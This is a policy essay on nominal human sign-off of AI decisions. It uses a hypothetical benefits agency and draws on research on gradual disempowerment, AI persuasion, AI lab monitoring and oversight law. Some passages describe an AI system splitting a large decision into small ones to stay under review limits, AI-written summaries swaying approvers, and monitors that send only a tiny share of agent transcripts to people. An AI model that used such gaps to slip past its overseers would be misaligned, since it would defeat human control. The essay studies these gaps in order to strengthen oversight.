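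The second review is blind only if the agency can't interfere with it. A caseworker who can see that a colleague signed the refusal may be swayed by it, and one who reports to the same manager may not want to embarrass anyone. The agency could also remove awkward files before handing over the list of cases. The auditor should draw the sample herself from the payment records, which include every claimant the agency decided to pay, and from the refusal letters it sent to the others.

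## Counting delegated decisions across an institution

An auditor can use planted errors and blind second reviews to test whether one team's sign-off works. Guarding against a gradual transfer of power to AI systems requires tracking how many decisions they settle across a whole agency, company or government. Counting only unsigned decisions would understate that total, as it would for a single team, because people may sign decisions without really reviewing them.

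### What researchers want to measure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because competition favours companies that hand over more authority to AI.

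Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, so that people notice the change in time. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. For culture, their measures include how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, they include the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

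Kulveit and colleagues suggest these measures for further work but don't define "primarily" or "unsupervised". If a statistician defined those words carelessly, nominal sign-off could make several of the measures inaccurate.

| Proposed measure | What a nominal sign-off would do to it |
|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | reduce it to zero if the signer counts as the decision-maker |
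| Scale of unsupervised AI spending | reduce it to zero if approval counts as supervision |
| Role of AI in legal processes and policymaking | make it look smaller if officials sign what a system drafted |
| Share of popular content created mainly by people | make it look larger if people put their names on AI text |
| AI's share of GDP | change little, if statisticians look at who did the work |
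| Complexity of legislation | nothing |

Suppose a retailer's AI system orders €40 million of stock a month, and a manager approves each day's orders with one click. If the manager only has time to examine orders worth €2 million a month, at least €38 million of the spending is unsupervised in practice, even though all of it is formally approved.

A regulator can't avoid the problem by using only the measures in the last two rows. AI's share of GDP might show that a country is handing over a lot of economic activity, but the regulator would still have to count decisions to know which agency or company to review. Kulveit and colleagues also expect evasion, arguing that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

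### The benefits agency's total

The benefits agency's approvers sign all 12,000 files a week, but they can properly review at most 1,500 at 12 minutes each. At least 10,500 files a week therefore go out without a proper review, more than ten times the limit of 1,000, even though a count of missing signatures gives zero. If the director were right that five minutes is enough, the number would still be at least 8,400.

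An approver may change a recommendation after a hasty look, so a file without a proper review isn't always a delegated decision. Even if all 240 of the week's overrides followed a hasty look, the AI system would have decided at least 10,260 cases. The true number is probably higher, since the calculation assumes that approvers spend every available hour on careful review and never defer to the system when reviewing carefully.

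For an institution with several departments, the auditor should do the calculation for each department and then add up the shortfalls:

files without proper review ≥ sum of max(0, V − C ÷ L)

As in Naito's inequality, V is a department's number of files, C its approvers' hours and L the time for one proper review. The "max" stops one department's spare time from cancelling another's shortfall. The agency with a hundred approvers could review 15,000 files a week at 12 minutes each, 3,000 more than it receives. If a government pooled the two agencies' figures, it would report 7,500 files without proper review instead of 10,500, although the second agency's approvers never open the first agency's files.

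The total also needs a limit. If forty offices each delegate 900 decisions a week, every office is below a limit of 1,000, but together they delegate 36,000. Without a limit on the total, an agency that exceeded its own limit could also get around it by dividing into smaller offices.

A capacity count like this assumes that the files sent to approvers contain the decisions that matter. An AI system can have a great deal of influence that doesn't appear in those files, even if approvers review every one properly.

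### Splitting a large decision into small ones

Suppose the agency's board must approve any plan to cut housing allowances for thousands of families. The AI system instead recommends cuts of €30 a month one family at a time, for about 80 families a week. After 50 weeks, about 4,000 families are losing a total of €120,000 a month. The board never voted on these cuts, and the weekly count never came near 1,000.

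Careful approvers might not have stopped it, because each cut could look reasonable on its own. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought. A €30 cut may fall within that zone, while a €300 cut would not.

To catch small decisions that add up to a large effect, the count has to include the money and people affected as well as the number of files, totaled over a year or more. It's hard to say which small decisions belong together, but an auditor could start by grouping those that change the same payment in the same direction.

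The same problem arises when a company releases a new AI model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Those decisions may have made the release inevitable by the time an executive signs. The paper calls for companies to record who made and who challenged the earlier decisions, and to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number would be informative, though a company could inflate it with trivial changes, just as approvers can inflate an override rate.

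### Approving in batches or by standing policy

One click can settle many cases, as when Cigna's doctors reportedly signed 50 refusals at a time. The count should therefore treat every outcome as a separate decision. If a manager approves 500 renewals together, that is 500 decisions, and the time she spent should be divided among them.

Standing policies are harder to classify. Suppose a manager signs a policy that lets the system renew 5,000 allowances a week without further approval. Whether the AI system settled those renewals depends on what the policy says:

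- If the policy is to renew whenever the rent and income are unchanged, the manager made the decision and the software only carries it out.
- If the policy is to renew whenever the system rates the risk of fraud as low, the system decides who gets the money.

An auditor can test a policy by giving its author ten case files without the system's ratings and asking what should happen in each. If the author can work out nearly every outcome from the policy alone, the decisions can fairly be called hers. Many policies will only partly pass this test, such as one that applies to claimants whose circumstances are "stable" but leaves the system to judge what that means.

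A policy can also remain in force after the person who understood it has left. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They want a named person to answer for such standing instructions too.

### Letting AI choose what reaches the approver

Suppose the agency can investigate 100 claimants a week for fraud, and the AI system picks them. Approvers study each case carefully and clear 60 of the claimants. The 60% override rate reflects the approvers' own judgment in these 100 cases. But the system alone decided to investigate those 60 innocent people and not to investigate the other 11,900 claimants.

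The system can narrow the options in the same way. If a claimant qualifies for any of eight support programmes but the system shows the approver only three, the approver may choose the best of the three and never learn that a better one existed.

Anthropic's checks on its own AI agents show how much selection can happen before a person sees anything. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system examines what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

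Anthropic has a good reason to select which transcripts people read. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would keep more than 400 people busy full time. The 50 selected cases are also supposed to be the most serious, so reading them is far more useful than reading 50 at random. But however well people judge those 50, they learn little about the other 99,950 or about transcripts the system never flagged.

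A count of delegated decisions should therefore include the cases and options that an AI system removed. The benefits agency would log one decision for each of the 12,000 claimants, recording whether to investigate them. An auditor could then check a random sample of the claimants the system passed over to see how well it had selected. The audit's results wouldn't change the count, because the system made the selection whether or not it chose well.

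### Letting AI write the case for approval

An approver may see every file and every option, but through a summary that the AI system wrote. If the summary persuades her, the log shows a human decision with detailed reasons.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive such systems are. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader and weren't told which. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

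Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

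The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

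Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a written recommendation contained that many, an approver with 90 seconds per file would have only about two and a half seconds to check each one.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a concern but didn't test it. Their participants were online volunteers giving opinions on political questions, with no file to check and no duty to get the answer right. They talked with the AI systems, whereas an approver usually reads a document. The researchers had also instructed the systems to persuade. A system that only summarises a file may not push for any outcome, although one tuned to win approvals would be closer to the experiment.

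AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That matters for elections but does little to reduce the risk in sign-off, because an approver only has to stay persuaded until she signs.

So the study is a reason to test AI-written summaries, but it doesn't provide a number for the agency's count. The agency could get that number by randomly giving some approvers the AI's summary and others only the evidence for the same files. If approvers with the summary refused 30% of claims and those without it refused 20%, the summary would account for about ten refusals in every hundred files.

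### How the choice of level changes the count in AI development

AI companies use AI systems to develop new ones, and a safeguard might require a review or a halt when people no longer control that work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how far AI has taken over this work. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

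Anthropic's AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A rule could give very different results depending on which level it used as its trigger:

| The rule counts work in which AI | Share of Anthropic's measured AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| works fully autonomously (AL5) | 0% |
| at least leads (AL4 or above) | 26% |
| at least collaborates (AL3 or above) | more than 90% |

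The scale is better than a count of signatures because it distinguishes degrees of influence, but a nominal sign-off could still distort ratings at the top of it. If a supervisor approved Claude's finished work unread, the work would in practice be close to AL5, but someone rating it from the records might see her approval and choose AL4. There's no evidence that this is common at Anthropic. However, human review there is under strain because it has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

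The ratings also need checking. Anthropic's own models made them from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. It isn't clear whether Claude would tend to overrate or underrate its own role. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would help settle that.

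Even an accurate rating could mislead if a rule waited for AL5. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also found the survey of Anthropic's staff too weak to provide much evidence about the risk. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence about what the models could do.

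A later METR investigation bore out the objection. After examining Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. A rule that counted only fully autonomous AI work would have missed this contribution.

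Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to score, so it may overstate real progress.

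A rule could instead use the pace of progress as its trigger. In a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Human sign-off can't change the pace, but with an estimate between 1.3 and 3, people could still dispute whether a company has reached a threshold of, say, 2.

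*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. Time use is especially hard to falsify with nominal sign-offs, because a five-second approval takes up almost none of the working day. The benefits agency could likewise report its staff time per decision, and 90 seconds would be hard to present as careful review. AI companies mostly report such figures voluntarily so far. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

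### When almost every decision counts

Many people would object that a count based on influence will soon include nearly every decision. At Anthropic, more than 90% of the measured work already involves AI as at least a collaborator. In an ordinary office, AI systems may search the archive, summarise the file and draft the letter, and each of these could sway a decision. The legal triggers based on the weight of an AI system's output have the same problem, since a low threshold also covers an agency with a hundred careful approvers. If every institution exceeds the limit, it no longer helps a regulator decide which ones to examine.

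Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, but they don't offer a test.

One answer is to separate the count from the decision about what to audit. If AI systems influence 90% of an institution's decisions, 90% is the correct figure, and a safeguard against gradual disempowerment requires it. Ordering an outside audit for every decision in that figure would be a mistake.

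The rule can instead set different limits depending on the stakes and whether the result can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. They also accept looser oversight of routine tasks, because accurate oversight takes a lot of resources.

Suppose the benefits agency's 12,000 files fall into three groups, each with its own limit on how many files can go without proper review. Its ten approvers start with the most serious group and spend 12 minutes on each file.

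| Type of decision | Files a week | Weekly limit | Properly reviewed | Not properly reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a benefit | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Reducing a payment | 2,400 | 500 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Renewing or granting in full | 9,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

The agency still triggers a review, but only because of the reduced payments. It would need 17 approvers to avoid the review, compared with 74 under the single limit of 1,000. A director might hire seven more people, but the cost of hiring 64 more would tempt her to look for a loophole.

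Graded limits give the agency a new reason to mislabel its decisions. It could call a reduction a "renewal at an adjusted rate", or let the AI system sort the files, in which case the system's output would again determine what people examine. The drafter should define the groups by what happens to the claimant's money, and should judge whether a decision is reversible by its effects on her, since restoring a payment after a month doesn't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

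The group with the lowest stakes still needs a limit, even if exceeding it only triggers a report. Kulveit and colleagues predict that institutions will stop investing in human skills once they expect to automate a task. If the agency stops training caseworkers because the system handles 9,000 renewals a week, it may still be able to reverse any single renewal easily but have no staff who could take over all 9,000.

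## Repairing the approval step or replacing it

The benefits agency's ten approvers caught nine of 60 planted errors. Their director's choice between repairing the approval step and replacing it depends mostly on why the approvers miss mistakes. A better screen won't help much if they have 90 seconds a file, and hiring more approvers won't help much if they have 15 minutes and still don't notice whose bank statement they are reading.

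### Giving approvers fewer files

Properly reviewing all 12,000 files each week, at 12 minutes per file, would take 2,400 hours, or 80 approvers. An agency that can't hire 70 more people could cap each approver's load at 30 files a day, which takes six hours to review. It would also need a rule for the 10,500 files a week above the cap. If the software releases them automatically, those claimants are no better protected than before. If the files wait for review, 42,000 claimants will be waiting after four weeks.

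The agency could also ask for fewer and larger approvals. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest letting an AI agent finish a coherent piece of work before showing it all to the approver. Suppose a claimant's housing allowance, disability supplement and heating grant all depend on the same letters and bank statements, and reviewing them separately would take 36 minutes. Reviewing them together might take 20, and the approver might notice that the system has used two different figures for the claimant's income. But an approver can miss a small mistake in a large file, so an auditor should plant errors in the larger files too.

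Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, an end to output targets, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The agency could have each approver spend three of her 30 hours deciding files without seeing the recommendation. At 20 minutes a file, the ten approvers would decide 90 files a week this way. Comparing their decisions with the hidden recommendations would give the agency a running estimate of how often the system is wrong. Rotating approvers between desks that all involve approving recommendations would do less to preserve their skills.

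These proposals draw on decades of automation research, but they come from a position paper that doesn't test them. An agency should therefore measure its catch rate before and after each change. It should also ask whether the vendor trains the system on the approvers' decisions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats hasty approvals as signs of success, the system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful reading even less likely.

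### Making approvers think before they agree

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before accepting an answer, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

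Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The results below cover the meals the AI got wrong.

| | Found the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
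| No AI | 49% | does not apply |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those meals without any AI. Across all the meals, the designs made no significant difference (people found 57% of ingredients, compared with 56%). These averages imply that people using the designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%.

That loss would matter a great deal at the agency because 98% of recommendations there are right. If both effects carried over, the approvers would stop about 46 more mistakes a week but introduce nearly 600 new ones. The implied loss is too uncertain, and the task too different, to treat these figures as a forecast, but they show why a test of a new screen must include sound recommendations as well as wrong ones.

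The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. An agency that chose its software by asking approvers which version they preferred might therefore pick the least effective one.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt. According to the paper's summary, the assumptions question reduced overreliance most. However, the group that got it did significantly better only when compared with the what-if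 group, not with the group that got no prompt. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. That task is closer to an official's work than choosing ingredients is. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For the agency, this suggests making the evidence easier to check, for example by showing the account holder's date of birth next to the claimant's instead of just a note that reads "savings above the limit".

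Having approvers judge each case before they see the system's recommendation is still worth trying, because it adds little work when they have to read the file anyway. It also creates a record of how often the system changes their minds. But an approver in a hurry can type "pay" every time and then accept whatever the system recommends, so the record alone doesn't prove independent judgment.

Approvers would have time to write reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing if the agency required them only in a random sample of files. At one minute each, reasons for 5% of the files would take ten of the approvers' 300 hours. The software should prompt for them only after the approver has made her choice, since otherwise she could read the sampled files carefully and click through the rest.

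### Using the same hours without signing everything

If the repairs don't raise the catch rate enough, the director can stop asking people to approve every file. The ten approvers' 300 hours are enough to examine 1,500 files properly, and she can decide which ones. One possible plan is this:

| Files that people examine | Number a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Files flagged by an automated check | 600 | 120 |
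| Every recommendation to end a benefit | 600 | 120 |
| A random sample of the rest | 300 | 60 |

The automated check would look for warning signs, such as a birth date on a bank statement that doesn't match the one on the claim. Such screening can work in another field, where Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Suppose the check flags 168 of the week's 240 wrong recommendations. Mistakes would then make up 28% of the flagged files instead of 2%, so approvers would be less likely to miss them just because they are rare. If approvers caught 60% of the flagged mistakes, they would stop about 101 a week, compared with 36 now.

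These rates are assumptions that the agency would have to test. The check might also miss the same problems the system misses, especially if the same vendor built both. If neither can detect that the agency undervalues seasonal income, the check will not flag it.

The plan also bars the system from ending a benefit on its own. Mitchell and colleagues call such limits "bounded autonomy" and recommend them to save people's attention for decisions that need it. The limits have to cover equivalent actions too, such as reducing a benefit to one euro.

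The random sample protects claimants as a group more than individually, because most wrong decisions will not be in it. In a normal week, it would contain about two mistakes. If the agency suspended automatic decisions whenever it found five or more, chance would cause a needless suspension roughly one week in 20. If a faulty update raised the error rate among these files to 3%, the first week's sample would trigger a suspension about 95% of the time.

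### Relying on appeals, or on people alone

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes bringing in human experts only when someone appeals an algorithm's decision. EU law on online platforms is similar. A platform may remove a post automatically but must involve qualified staff if the user complains, as Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) explains. The article questions whether a later review can undo the harm caused by the removal.

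Appeals focus human attention on disputed cases, but they miss people who don't know that a decision was wrong or can't face the paperwork. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to challenge a PxDx refusal. A benefits agency could reduce the harm by delaying each cut for a month and continuing to pay anyone who appeals. If the agency made 2,400 cuts a week, each worth €30 a month, the delay would cost up to €72,000 a week. Sixteen more approvers could properly review the same cuts before they took effect, and might well cost less.

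The remaining option is to keep AI out of the decision. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) recommends that police pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence about it. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can calculate an error rate for a system that produces free text on almost any subject, and that human oversight rests on assumptions that don't hold for these systems. Their paper is a preprint about policing, and the argument applies less to a system that only recommends paying or refusing a benefit.

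If caseworkers needed 20 minutes to decide each file without AI, the agency would need about 134 caseworkers for all 12,000 files. That would be hard to justify for routine renewals. Deciding without AI may be justified for accusations of fraud, which are fewer and can ruin someone's life.

### What happens to the count when people stop signing

Under the agency's original rule, the plan would raise the number of unsigned decisions from zero to 10,500 a week and trigger an outside review. The approvers would still examine as many files as they could, but the agency would no longer claim that they examined the rest. Dropping the nominal sign-offs therefore makes the delegation count under the rule.

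It also shows that the rule penalizes honesty, because a director who drops worthless signatures triggers a review that keeping them would have avoided. The incentive to keep them disappears if the trigger doesn't depend on signatures, or if the agency has to prove that its approvers really decide. Under either approach, the agency has to account for at least 10,500 decisions both before and after it drops the signatures, so it gains nothing by paying people to click. A drafter could also give agencies a few months to correct their past figures without a penalty, provided the review still goes ahead.

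*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look safe without explaining what the person does. One example it gives is the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a person played a role and so gave companies a reason to claim that a person was involved.

The agency can't legally drop signatures for decisions with significant effects unless Article 22 of the GDPR permits it to make those decisions solely by automated means. Without that permission, the decisions weren't legal with nominal sign-offs either.

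### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Fixing one agency's approvals does not settle whether lawmakers should treat human oversight as a safeguard at all. Green argues that treating it as one makes flawed systems look acceptable. When officials who distrust an algorithm promise that staff will override it, critics relent, and the agency adopts a system it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

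Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, which raises the concerns about errors and due process again.

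Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. The justification would have to address whether the use is acceptable at all, whether the decision needs human discretion, and whether the algorithm is reliable. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need experiments showing that people can provide it, ideally first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

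Green's requirement to test human oversight before launch rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. Michigan would have had to show that its staff could catch MIDAS's false fraud accusations, and the 44% error rate among the cases they reviewed suggests it would have failed. But such a test can't show how carefully reviewers will read cases in their sixth month, so the monitoring Green also proposes is essential. A council that receives more reports than it can read may also approve them in name only.

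Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify some systems. Someone who thinks police facial recognition is unjust would still object even if staff corrected all its mistakes, and might worry that accurate matches would lead to more surveillance. Planted errors can't settle this objection, because it isn't about accuracy.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

Crootof and colleagues are often closer to Green than to his opponents. They criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. The three authors disagree with one another about the merits of algorithms and take no position on whether to delegate decisions to them. They want lawmakers to state what the person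 is for and then regulate the whole system of people and machines, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

Their list of roles still contains the best defence of human involvement, because several roles don't depend on catching many errors. A person can treat claimants with dignity, explain decisions to them, or take over when the software fails. A caseworker who tells people that their benefits are ending may therefore be worth employing even if she never changes an outcome.

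Catch rates are a poor measure of these roles, but an agency can't use the roles to claim an exemption that depends on people making the decisions. The drafter could let the agency keep the caseworker as a contact for claimants while the rule treats the decision as delegated. If her job is to take over in a breakdown, the agency should test whether she can, for example by switching the system off for a day.

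### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

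Neither article requires someone to approve every benefit decision or sets a minimum catch rate. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. Two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Both confirmations can still be nominal if the second person relies on the first.

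A Verfassungsblog article argues that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman overseers, who are supposed to monitor systems they may not fully understand, detect problems, interpret their output and intervene. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate such systems. The final text, like that draft, names automation bias, but an approver who has been told about it may still have only 90 seconds to review each file.

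The EU has postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agency preparing for them could reasonably choose screening, audits and a working stop button instead of requiring a signature on every file.

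### Who takes the blame

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

Green describes how this happened in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed its human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the people who chose and sold the system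 more responsible.

A nominal sign-off makes this easier because it attaches a name to every mistake. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, such as the companies that create AI products. At the benefits agency, the rule could make the director answerable for the catch rate, since she decides how many approvers to assign and how many files they get. Approvers should keep some responsibility, or they would have one less reason to read the files. It seems fair to hold an approver responsible for a file she had time to examine, and to protect her if she reports that she didn't have time.

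### Whether penalties restored real review after robo-signing

The US foreclosure scandal of 2010 shows what can happen when authorities penalise the institution. In about half of US states, a lender usually must go to court to take a borrower's home. To prove the debt, an employee signs an affidavit swearing that she knows the facts or has checked the records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they said. That left him about a minute for each. Other lenders had similar practices, which became known as "robo-signing".

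In 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to hire consultants to review past foreclosures. The consultants cost well over $1 billion. In January 2013 the regulators ended most of the reviews early and arranged cash payments to borrowers instead. Checking the files afterwards was slow and expensive, which is a reason to find nominal sign-offs before they accumulate.

The 2012 National Mortgage Settlement did more to change how people worked. The five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion package with the federal government and 49 states. The terms required employees to review the evidence before signing affidavits, banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste, and had an independent monitor check compliance.

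It's hard to tell how much the review of affidavits improved. Foreclosures also became less common in the following years, which would have given staff more time for each one even without a penalty. But penalties didn't stop people everywhere from signing documents they hadn't checked. In March 2015 the US Justice Department announced a settlement of more than $50 million with JPMorgan Chase, one of the five companies. The bank acknowledged that it had filed more than 50,000 improperly signed notices telling bankruptcy courts about changes in homeowners' mortgage payments. The people who signed them did so under penalty of perjury but had not checked that they were accurate. More than 25,000 of the notices carried the names of former employees or of staff who had nothing to do with checking them.

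The federal rule requiring such notices took effect in December 2011, so the bank probably filed most of them after the affidavit scandal became public. A regulator who finds nominal sign-offs on one type of decision should therefore also sample the other documents the organisation's staff sign.
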